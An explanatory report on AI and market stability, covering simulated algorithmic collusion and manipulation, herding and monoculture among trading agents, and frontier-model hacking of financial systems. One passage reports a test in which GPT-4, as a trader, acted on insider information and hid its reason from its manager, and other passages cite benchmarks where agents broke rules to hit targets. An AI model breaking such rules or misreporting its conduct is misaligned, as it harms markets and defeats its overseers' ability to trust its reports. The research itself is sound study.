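### Who pays, and is it collusion?

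According to the paper's formulas, two competing speculators would earn an average of about 49 each per round in these markets, and two cartel members about 55 each. The programs earned about 54 each in both the quiet and the noisy market. In the quiet market, the information-insensitive investors lost about 108 per round in total. They would have lost about 98 to competing speculators, so most of their loss came from knowing less and only about 10 from the collusion. In the noisy market, they lost 88 and noise traders lost 20.

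Collusion affects other people because it makes the price less informative. In the euro example, competing traders move the price two-thirds of the way to the asset's true value, while a cartel moves it only halfway. Dou and colleagues also found that greater collusion made the market less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price more.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract. They define collusion by its results, requiring that profits exceed the competitive level and that each trader be able to gain for a while by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection is strong for the noisy market, where two programs make the same mistake. Dou and colleagues concede that this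 would probably not count as collusion by the standard of an influential earlier study of pricing algorithms. The objection is weaker for the quiet market, where the programs' reactions make deviation unprofitable, just as a cartel's threats would. Whether the law requires intent is a separate question.

### Pushing up a price for trend followers

The same three economists have also studied programs that manipulate prices together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) adds investors who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. It also includes arbitrageurs, who have a limited ability to trade against wrong prices.

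Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from €100 to €102. Two speculators buy together until the price reaches €104, paying €102 on average. Trend followers notice the rise and buy too, pushing the price to €107. The speculators sell to them at an average of €105, and the price falls back to €102. The speculators have made €3 a share, and the trend followers own shares worth €3 less than they paid.

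This strategy is harder to coordinate than simple restraint. Near the bubble's peak, each speculator would rather sell before the other does, so a plan that suited both at the start no longer suits either. Punishing an early deviation also has little effect, because no large bubble has formed and there is little profit to take away. Ordinary Q-learning did not find this strategy. Programs with a planning module, which predicts how today's trades will change later prices, found it and sustained it using a more complicated set of price triggers. They did this without communicating, but only when trend following was strong. Goldstein (2026) describes the sale as a crash-like reversal, so the danger is instability as well as unfair profit.

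The result depends on trend followers who keep trading despite their losses. Real trend followers might change their strategy or run out of money, though new ones may replace them. The result also concerns programs designed to plan ahead, so a firm that uses a simple execution algorithm has less reason to worry.

### Can one program learn to manipulate alone?

Earlier simulations had produced manipulation by a single program, but they differ in how much of the manipulation their designers built in. In 2016, Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang gave a program a list of actions that included spoofing, and it learned when those actions were profitable. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most successful strategies and varies them, in an artificial market with trend followers. The algorithm found how to pump up a price and then sell, although nobody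 had told it to manipulate. In 2022, David Byrd trained a spoofing detector on a hand-written spoofing program in a simulated exchange. Byrd then replaced that program with one that learned only from its profits, and the new program found spoofing to be the best strategy. When Byrd used the detector to change the new program's rewards, it stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though it earned less.

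All of these programs trained in markets that responded to their orders. A program trained only on recorded prices can't learn to manipulate the market, because the recording stays the same whatever it does. Simulators that include market impact make training more realistic, but they also let programs learn to manipulate prices.

Manipulation can be profitable even without trend followers if market impact is nonlinear. Suppose an order for one share moves the price by one cent, but an order for 16 shares moves it by only four cents, the square root of 16. A trader buys 16 shares one at a time, paying between one and 16 cents above the starting price, or 8.5 cents on average. She then sells all 16 at once, which lowers the price from 16 cents above the start to 12. Even if she sells every share at that lower price, she gains 3.5 cents per share. If impact were proportional to order size, her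 sale would push the price back to where it started, and she would lose money.

To use such an opportunity, a trader has to know how orders move prices, but estimates of that effect are poor. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, therefore compared two ways of finding the opportunity. The simulated price changed by θ · |v|^δ when the program traded v shares, with δ = 0.1, so large orders had little more impact than small ones. The program had 21 steps in which to trade and had to begin and end with no shares.

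An optimiser calculated the best plan from a formula, using either the formula's true values or estimates from 500 or 5,000 simulated past orders. A reinforcement-learning program did not know the formula and practised for 500 rounds. The table shows their average profit over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths of a currency unit. For the optimisers that used estimates, this profit figure is averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

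| Method | Low volatility (0.002) | Medium (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, true impact | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Optimiser, estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Optimiser, estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 rounds | 5 | 5 | 11 |

The optimiser performed badly because of estimation error. At medium volatility, estimating δ from 500 orders gave 0.79 instead of 0.1, and the optimiser treated its estimates as exact. The learning program did not need this estimation step. At medium volatility, it was the only method in the table with a statistically significant profit, and its results varied much less than the others'. At low volatility, the optimiser with 5,000 orders did better.

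The high-volatility column is the most realistic, because Tsaknaki and colleagues derived its volatility from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. No method made a significant profit at that level. The successful results came from markets where volatility was 5.6 and 8.4 times lower.

Another reason for caution is that the program's reward, as the paper defines it, grows with purchases and does not equal the cash earned. The program learned to buy for 20 steps and then had to sell because it was required to end with no shares. When the researchers reversed a sign in the reward, the program sold first instead. Much of the strategy that the program seemed to discover may therefore have come from the reward. Still, the paper shows convincingly that a trader can profit from market impact without a correct theory of it.

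### Language-model traders under pressure

A language model can find a forbidden trade without millions of rounds of practice, because its training data describes many such trades. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 act as a trader at an invented firm. It received messages saying that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. It then received a tip about a merger that was not yet public, although its manager had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable. GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs, and in about 90% of those cases it hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. It broke the rule less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or warned it more explicitly.

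The researchers designed this one scenario to provoke misconduct, so it showed that such behaviour was possible but not how common it would be. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Later tests covered more models, though few involved trading. In 2024, Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy asked language models to act as the head of a financial firm and decide whether to use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in their willingness to do so, which also depended on the expected profit and how strict the regulation was, much as economists would predict for people. In December 2025, Li and colleagues published ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 workplace tasks in which an agent can reach its performance target more easily by breaking a rule. The twelve models tested broke the rule in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, and nine of them did so in 30% to 50%.

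The results vary too widely for a firm to infer its own agent's behaviour from the average. These tests also leave out the difficulty of recognising market abuse. An instruction to misuse customers' money is plainly wrong, but a spoofing order looks like any other until the trader cancels it. An agent that refuses an obvious crime might still place and cancel orders in a harmful pattern if it judges each order separately.

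Language models may also collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level in a simulated product market, without being told to collude. They also found that small changes to the wording of the agents' instructions strongly affected how high the prices went. The finding may not carry over to securities, because a trader only influences the market price, whereas a shop sets its own.

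### From the simulation to a real market

Goldstein argues that experiments with algorithms should predict real behaviour better than experiments with people, because a program cannot detect whether it is in a laboratory. The argument is reasonable for a Q-learning table, though less so for a language model, which may detect that it is being tested. But even a program that behaves the same way in both settings will produce different results if the real market differs from the simulated one.

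**Training time.** Dou and colleagues' programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during American trading hours, this would take between about three and 8,500 years. At one round per millisecond, it would take between about six hours and eight and a half years, but the asset's true value would also have to become known every millisecond. No firm could learn this way with real money. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds train such programs in simulators first. This solves the problem of time but leaves open who plays the rivals in the simulator.

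**Stable rivals.** In the experiments, the programs learn together until none of them has changed its strategy for a million rounds. Real firms train their programs separately and retrain them often. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tested pricing programs that had learned to collude against rivals they had not trained with. The collusion consistently broke down, because each program had adapted to the behavior of its training partner. It held up better when the programs had fewer strategies to choose from. This is the best evidence against assuming that simulated collusion carries over directly to real markets, though it also comes from a simulation, and one of shops rather than financial markets.

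**New entrants.** Dou and colleagues varied the number of speculators from two to nine, and the programs generally captured a smaller share of the possible cartel gains as the number grew. The number stayed fixed during each run, so no newcomer could enter. A newcomer that knows an asset is worth €2 and sees it trading at €1.50 will buy, and in a quiet market its purchases would set off the others' punishment. Collusion is therefore more plausible where few firms have the data or speed to compete. Human traders have colluded in larger groups, but some of them communicated to do it. In 1994, Christie and Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their spreads wide. Investigators later found that some dealers had telephoned others to enforce the custom.

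**Dissimilar algorithms.** All the speculators in the main experiments use Q-learning with the same settings and know the asset's exact value. Dou and colleagues report that the results hold for a broad range of learning rates, and also when the market maker uses Q-learning. These experiments are still far from a market where one firm uses a neural network, another a fixed rule and a third a language model. Real firms also disagree about what an asset is worth. A sharp price move may mean that a rival has different information, but a price-trigger strategy would respond as if the rival had deviated from collusion.

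In the simulations, price-trigger collusion dominated only when a typical noise order was less than about 3% of the size of a speculator's order, and few real markets have so little noise. Collusion through learning bias doesn't require low noise, but any firm with a better program can profit by abandoning it. Based on these simulations, lasting collusion is therefore most plausible in a market with little noise and a few firms that use similar software, perhaps bought from the same supplier.

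The closest real-world evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied stations that seemed to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted an algorithm, and the rise took about a year to appear. Researchers can't yet repeat the study for securities because, as Goldstein notes, they have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

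## When many traders rely on the same models

Trading programs can move a market together without colluding. If a hundred trading agents use the same language model to read the same news, they may all sell in the same minute, even if none of them is reacting to the others. Researchers call it a model monoculture when many firms depend on the same or very similar models and data. A monoculture also makes attacks more rewarding, because a false report that misleads one trader will probably mislead the rest.

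### From one error to a falling market

Suppose a data vendor records a manufacturer's debt as €800 million instead of €80 million. The mistake could spread in five steps:

1. Forty funds buy this vendor's data. Their programs forecast a bankruptcy and sell the shares on the same morning.
2. There are too few buyers near the current price, and the share falls by 8%.
3. Investors who never saw the false figure react to the fall. Trend followers sell, and so do funds with a rule to cut any holding that has lost more than 5%.
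4. Market makers see large orders all in one direction and suspect that the sellers know something. They offer to buy fewer shares at lower prices, so each further sale moves the price more.
5. Funds that have lost money on this share sell others to reduce their risk, and the fall reaches companies whose data were correct.

The first step happens because the funds share a vendor. It could also happen if they used the same language model or trained their own models on the same price history. Even funds with different models and data may act alike if they have the same goal. For instance, programs designed to keep a portfolio's risk constant all have to sell when prices begin to swing more widely. The later steps require only a shared price, which every trader sees. The tariff rumour of April 2025 may have spread in both ways, first through posts and then through the price.

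### Why more traders may not mean more opinions

In a large market, individual errors tend to cancel out. Let each of N traders place an order that is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between any two traders' orders, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The standard deviation of the average order is then

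√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

For 100 independent traders this is √(1/100), or 0.1. If the correlation is 0.3, it is √(30.7/100), or about 0.55.

| Number of traders | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.608 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.554 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.548 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.548 |

The result never falls below √ρ, which is 0.548 here, however many traders join. The average order from the 100 correlated traders varies as much as the average from only 3.3 independent traders (100/30.7).

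If one unit represents 1,000 shares, the traders' combined order is typically about 10,000 shares when the traders are independent and 55,400 when they are correlated. The larger order moves the price 5.5 times as far if impact is proportional to order size, or 2.4 times as far if it follows the square-root law.

Correlated orders aren't always harmful. If a company is failing, its share price should fall quickly, and it does so because many people sell. The danger is a shared reaction that is mistaken or far larger than the news justifies.

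### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down about 4% for the day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The market regulators SEC and CFTC published a reconstruction that September.

At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts gain or lose value with the index. The company used a fixed-rule algorithm that was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid large holdings, so they soon resold the contracts, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

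All this trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. After a minute in which 10,000 contracts traded, it would sell 900 in the next. If other programs then traded those 900 among themselves ten times, volume would rise by 9,000, and the algorithm would sell about 1,700 in the following minute. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

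At 2:45 the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds, and the price of futures began to recover. The disruption was worse for individual shares. Many market makers' systems had stopped automatically because prices were moving so much, and without the usual buyers and sellers, some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000.

In this account, the crash did not require a program that learns. Different models alone would not have prevented it, since the main programs already differed. One sold steadily by volume, while the others traded rapidly to keep their holdings small. Each rule was reasonable on an ordinary day, but the programs' trades fed back on one another through volume and price. The closest thing to a monoculture was that many firms had, as a safety precaution, set their systems to stop on similar signals.

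The causes are still in dispute. The exchange's owner, CME, objected to the emphasis on one sale. In 2017 Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun found from transaction records that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. American prosecutors charged the British trader Navinder Sarao with contributing to the crash by spoofing the same futures. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but economists disagree about how much his orders mattered.

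### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding, in the strict sense, means copying other traders even when one's own information suggests a different trade. In a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested language models in a trading game that earlier researchers had used with people.

In the basic game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders take turns, and each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Suppose the first trader gets a hint that the asset is worth 100 and buys at 50. The price rises to 70, because everyone can infer the hint from the purchase. If the second trader gets a hint that the asset is worth 0, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so she should sell at 70. Buying because the first trader bought would be a mistake, since the price already reflects what that purchase revealed.

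The language models made this kind of mistake less often than people had. They relied mostly on their own hints, so Hansen and Lee suggested that AI advice could reduce the bubbles that arise when investors follow one another. However, the models herded when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit in versions of the game where herding was profitable. Herding can be profitable when the market maker isn't sure there is any news, because the price then responds too little to a run of purchases.

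This is good evidence that language models copy others less than people do, but much weaker evidence that their orders will differ, because the experimenters gave each trader a separate hint. If two agents read the same headline and both follow it faithfully, they place the same order without either copying the other.

In another 2025 experiment, Henning, Camerer and colleagues put language models in a market game known for producing bubbles among people. The models kept prices near the asset's true value, but their strategies varied less than people's. Instructions can restore some variety. Also in 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira found that language models in a simulated market would act as value investors, trend followers or market makers when told to, so two copies of one model can trade against each other.

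### How few independent advisers?

The most detailed model of how shared AI affects a whole market is a simulation of automated wealth management in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, by the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli (2026). Each client has an agent that forms a view of 20 large American shares, proposes a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents follow formulas rather than using real language models. A typical run has 3,000 clients over five years, and in the main case their agents manage 5% of the market.

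The background prices come from real returns between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days so that calm and turbulent periods stay mostly intact. The agents' orders move these prices according to the square-root law, and the effect fades over the following days. Half the agents have a volatility target, a rule that reduces shareholdings when prices swing more widely. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves shareholdings after a loss of more than 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after a large market move.

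Kohli first calculates how similar the agents' views are. Let h be the part of a view that comes from the client's own circumstances, c the correlation between the opinions of different providers' models, and H the chance that two random clients use the same provider. Clients of the same provider have views with a correlation of 1 − h, and clients of different providers (1 − h)c. The average is

ρ = (1 − h) · [H + (1 − H)c]

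One provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. The value of c, 0.48, is from a simulation by Ross, Lo and colleagues at MIT in which language models traded a single asset and more capable models behaved more alike. With h at 0.4, the correlation is 0.49, so the views of millions of clients are only as varied as those of about two independent investors (1/0.49). Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor. Even if every client had a different provider, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5, because the outputs of different models are still correlated.

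The figure of two is much less certain than it looks. Kohli cites no measurement for h and elsewhere in the paper tests values from 0.2 to 0.9, a range over which the formula gives from 1.5 to 12 independent investors. The chatbot figures also count every kind of use, most of which is unrelated to investing.

### From a fall to further sales

The second part of the theory concerns rules under which investors sell because prices have fallen. Portfolio insurance, which contributed to the October 1987 crash, worked this way. Suppose an investor has €100 and doesn't want to end up with less than €80. Under a simple version of the rule, she holds €60 in shares, three times the €20 she can afford to lose. If shares fall by 10%, her holding is worth €54 and her total wealth is €94. She can now afford to lose only €14, so she sells €12 of shares to reduce her holding to €42.

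If many investors do this, their sales push the price down again. Let κ (kappa) be the further fall that such sales cause for each 1% fall. The total is then

initial fall × (1 + κ + κ² + …) = initial fall / (1 − κ)

Kohli calls 1/(1 − κ) the synchronised-liquidation multiplier. An initial fall of 1% becomes 2% if κ is 0.5 and 5% if it is 0.8. If κ is 1 or above, the falls never stop. The value of κ grows in proportion to the share of the market that follows the rule, so in theory the market collapses once that share passes a critical level.

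The full simulation never came near that point in the realistic range, because under the square-root law each further sale moves the price less. Even when price impact was proportional, every agent followed risk rules and the agents held 20% of the market, the estimated κ was only 0.06. That estimate covers only the reaction to the previous day's price and may miss slower feedback. Still, the damage in the simulation seems to come mostly from agents selling at the same time in response to the same turbulence, and less from sales that trigger further sales.

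### What made the simulated market fall

Kohli measured this damage as the five-day fall caused by the agents that was exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These figures are rough, since another set of runs gave almost 2% for the 5% case. The falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client only once a month. Overall volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the problem.

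These falls were about the same size whether agents had independent views or all used one provider. When agents held their views strongly, the falls were slightly smaller with a single provider. This is mainly because an agent that comes to dislike one share usually buys another. The whole index falls only when agents reduce their total shareholdings, which they do in the simulation mostly because of the risk rules.

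The slight reduction comes from the square-root law. If the prices of two shares move by the square root of the orders the market hasn't yet absorbed, selling one unit of each lowers both by 1. But if a shared view had already led agents to buy four units of the first and sell four of the second, the first would be 2 above its normal price and the second 2 below. Selling one more unit of each would then leave them at +1.73 and −2.24, so their average would fall by only 0.25. When Kohli made impact proportional to order size, this offset disappeared and concentration had no measurable effect in either direction.

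The result depends on what the agents can assess. Their assessments of 20 separate shares largely cancel out across the index. A real language model could also predict a recession and move every client into cash, in which case the number of people using that model would matter a great deal.

Kohli's own test of false information supports this objection. For five days, the agents of some or all providers became too pessimistic, as they might after an attack on a news source. The index fell by up to 1.05% when the error affected only the provider with 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the error affected every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% however the clients were divided. Having many providers therefore limits the damage from a flaw in one model, but not from false information that affects them all.

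Kohli also concludes that concentration causes crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares at once. This happened in August 2007, when hedge funds with similar computer-chosen portfolios all sold together. They suffered exceptional losses, although the S&P 500 ended the week higher. In the simulation, more strongly held views raised the largest five-day movements of shares relative to the index from 3.3% to 4.5%. The evidence that concentration itself caused the crowding is weaker. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced these movements by only 1% to 5%, which is within or at the margin of error. More personalised advice reduced them by 10% to 15%.

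In replays of real crises, the agents did the most harm when the crash was sudden. If they had managed 10% of the market in 2020, these shares would have fallen 8.6 percentage points further than the 39.7% they actually lost. In 2008, however, the low would have been 1.5 points higher, because the agents sold early and had begun to buy again before the market reached it.

### Remedies for selling in step

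Kohli tested several remedies on identical simulated markets, with agents managing 5% of each market. The table shows how much each remedy changed the rare five-day fall described above.

| Remedy | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
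| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Capping agents' share of trading on busy days | −35% (±4) |
| Giving agents different risk thresholds | −52% (±6) |
| The last three remedies together | −63% (±4) |

Adding noise was the worst idea. It made the agents replace their portfolios more than eleven times a year and cost clients the equivalent of 2.3% of their wealth annually. The three remedies that worked all change how agents act without changing their opinions. For example, if every agent sells when volatility reaches 20%, they all sell on the same day, but different thresholds between 16% and 24% would spread out the sales. Together, the three remedies had no measurable cost to clients and halved the damage from a false story that deceived every provider.

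The best remedy depends on which rule the agents share. When every agent had a volatility target, different thresholds reduced the fall by 65%, while slower trading reduced it by only 19%. When every agent had a drawdown rule, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, and different thresholds had no clear effect.

The combination reduced the fall by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions, but all of them leave out investors who might buy when agents have pushed prices too low, and faster traders who might sell before the agents do. When Kohli assumed that buyers would retreat more sharply under stress, one of three markets without the remedies collapsed completely. The simulation also slows every agent at once. A firm that slowed its trading alone might sell after its competitors, at lower prices, so firms may not choose the remedy without a common rule.

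Supervisors would first need to know how large the problem is. Kohli built an index from the total orders of all agents, public share returns and an estimate of market impact. Across 240 simulated markets of different kinds, the index explained 56% of the variation in later falls, and concentration among providers explained none. Nobody yet collects the total orders of AI advisers in a real market.

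### Project Logos

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate a market using language-model agents. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the agents will act as portfolio managers, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the agents interpret information, how they respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

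According to its poster, BIS's *Project Logos* also aims to examine how agents amplify shocks under stress and to test ways of changing their behaviour, which goes beyond most published experiments. BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report. It lists the project as ongoing and has not yet published results.

Logos could test the assumption that most limits Kohli's model, because its language-model agents can decide to leave the market. But it will be a simulation, and its results may depend heavily on how the researchers word the agents' instructions. If they give every agent the same instructions, they may find more agreement than there would be among firms that write their own.

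### Steadier markets or larger crashes?

Those who expect AI to steady markets usually argue that it brings information into prices sooner and makes trading easier. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024) expect both effects in normal times, as well as better risk management, in their International Monetary Fund blog post *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*. They point to American share prices after the Federal Reserve publishes its meeting minutes. Since 2017, prices have more often moved in the same direction in the first 15 seconds as they have after 15 minutes, whereas earlier the two movements seemed unrelated. This is suggestive, but the Fed publishes minutes only eight times a year, and other improvements in trading technology could explain the change.

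Abbas and colleagues, economists at the IMF, expect the opposite in a crisis. Exchange-traded funds run by AI replace their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed ones take much longer than a year. Several AI-run funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which they see as a sign of possible herd-like selling. But turnover counts purchases as well as sales, so higher turnover doesn't show that the funds all sold together.

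Officials have become more concerned over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall told a British parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at present, though herding was something to monitor, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In "Principals and Agents", a speech that the Bank dates to 11 November 2026, Hall warned that agents might amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. The statements are compatible because the first describes present conditions and the second a possible future. The Bank has also begun testing for herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

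Five days after Hall's speech, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He said a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt the wider market, but added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. In the Fed's latest survey of its market contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The worries Reuters lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complicated loans to AI companies and disappointing AI profits, so the 87% does not measure concern about herding.

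Barr also applied the argument to bank deposits. AI agents that manage people's savings might detect a better interest rate or a sign that a bank is in trouble and move the money automatically. If many did so at once, the bank and its regulators would have less time to respond than in an ordinary run.

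## AI-assisted attacks on the computer systems of finance

Attackers can also disrupt a market by breaking into the computers it runs on, whether or not anyone there uses AI to trade. Banks and exchanges have dealt with hackers for decades, but the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, now make hacking faster and cheaper because they can find software flaws, write programs that exploit them and carry out long parts of a break-in without help.

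### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as read a file of passwords. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is the maker's correction. A break-in at a bank typically has four stages:

1. The attacker finds a vulnerability in a system she can reach from outside.
2. She writes an exploit and adapts it to the bank's particular set-up.
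3. Once inside, she looks for passwords and further flaws that lead from the first computer to more important ones.
4. She steals money or data, encrypts files for ransom, or alters records.

Frontier models can help at every stage of an attack. They read code far faster than people do, and they can combine several minor flaws, each of which a bank might reasonably have put off fixing, into one serious attack. In the BIS paper *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) point out that hacking suits AI unusually well because each step produces output, such as an error message or log entry, that immediately shows whether it worked. Trading gives much poorer feedback, since the profit or loss on a trade is an unreliable sign of whether the forecast was good.

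Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the hardest short tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%. In some attempts, both models also took over an entire simulated company network. That attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Models released at the end of 2025 had completed only about a third of the attack on average.

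Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These are prices per attempt, so if a $75 attempt worked once in a thousand tries, each successful break-in would cost $75,000.

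The simulated networks also had nobody defending them, so the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cautions that the tests don't show that models can reliably attack well-defended targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* reports that the three institutions jointly warned in May that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. The warning is convincing for finding flaws, but the AISI tests don't support it for a whole attack on a bank whose staff are monitoring its systems.

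### The patching gap

By convention, a researcher who finds a serious software flaw tells the maker first and allows it time, often 90 days, to write a patch before the flaw becomes public. After that, attackers used to need weeks to develop a working exploit. According to the ESRB, frontier models reportedly do it in well under a day. The patch helps attackers, because comparing the program before and after the patch shows which lines changed and therefore where the flaw was. Every firm that has not yet installed the patch is a possible target.

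A firm's safety depends on the gap between two dates:

days exposed = day the firm installs the patch − day an exploit is ready

Suppose a software maker releases a patch on day 0. A bank takes three days to confirm that the flaw is real and serious, four to find every system that contains it, and eight to test the patch. It then waits five days for a weekend when markets are closed, so it installs the patch on day 20. All the figures in the table below are assumptions, though the attacker's times reflect the change from weeks to hours that the ESRB describes.

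| Situation | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before frontier AI | Day 30 | Day 20 | None (10 to spare) |
| Only the attacker uses AI | Day 1 | Day 20 | 19 |
| The attacker and the bank use AI | Day 1 | Day 6 | 5 |
| Both use AI, but the bank's system is old | Day 1 | Day 60 | 59 |

In the third case, the bank patches 70% faster but is still worse off than it was before frontier AI. To close the gap completely, it would have to install the patch within a day, which would leave almost no time for testing.

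Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical vulnerabilities in a public American database and found that the daily average rose from about seven in 2018–21 to ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 after 1 April 2026. They caution that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. The count doesn't measure attacks, and defenders may have found some of the flaws first.

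But each flaw that affects the bank takes work to fix. If 2% of them do, the bank had to fix 1.4 a week when ten new flaws were appearing each day, and it has to fix 2.8 a week now that twenty are. A team that can fix two a week used to keep up but now falls behind by about 40 a year. The Bank of England's scenarios for the coming years depend largely on how this backlog changes. It stays roughly stable in the best case, while in the worst it rises sharply and attackers exploit the same flaws at several firms at once.

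Faster patching carries its own risk because patches sometimes break things. If one patch in 200 causes an outage, a bank that installs 73 a year will have an outage about every three years, and one that installs 146 will have one about every 16 months. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. The ESRB cites estimates that the crashes cost America's 500 largest companies more than $5 billion.

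None of this helps against a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. The bank is exposed from the day the attacker has an exploit until somebody else finds the flaw and it is fixed, which may take years.

### What markets depend on

The harm from a break-in depends on which part of the market it stops. If one exchange closes for an afternoon, a pension fund buying 200,000 shares can wait, or its broker can use another exchange. A fund that has to sell that day to repay its investors has a more serious problem.

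A clearing house is much harder to replace. If it stops, members don't know how much collateral they owe that day or whether their trades will settle, and they can't move thousands of open contracts to a competitor overnight. The ESRB considers such market infrastructure particularly vulnerable for this reason.

The members also need a working payment system. Suppose a solvent trading firm owes its clearing house €20 million by noon, and the payment system fails at eleven. The firm has the money but can't deliver it. Unless the clearing house extends the deadline, it has to treat the firm as if it had defaulted.

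All these institutions run on technology that other people build: rented cloud computers, commercial operating systems, security programs, and open-source code that volunteers may maintain. They also need electricity and telephone networks. The Bank of England warns that disruption in those sectors could spread quickly to finance.

### Why wrong records can be worse than an outage

Staff notice an outage and can usually restart the system from a copy. But if an intruder quietly changes records, the system keeps running and people keep trading on the false figures.

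Suppose a clearing house requires a deposit of €500 for each of two million futures contracts, or €1 billion in total, and an intruder lowers the requirement to €450. Members are unlikely to complain about paying less, but the clearing house would hold €100 million too little, and it may find out only when a member fails. A cruder change, such as moving one firm's shares to another, would probably be noticed sooner because both firms keep their own records and compare them.

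Backups copy false records along with true ones, so they don't solve the problem. If the intruder began altering records three weeks before anyone noticed, the last reliable backup is three weeks old, and staff have to reconstruct every trade since. By then, buyers have resold their shares and banks have lent against them, so correcting one entry affects people who had nothing to do with the attack. The institution may also have to suspend service while it works out which balances are right.

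Hackers hid false payments in this way long before frontier AI existed. In February 2016, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank through its connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Their malware deleted records of the transfers and interfered with the printed confirmations, which gave the thieves more time to move the money.

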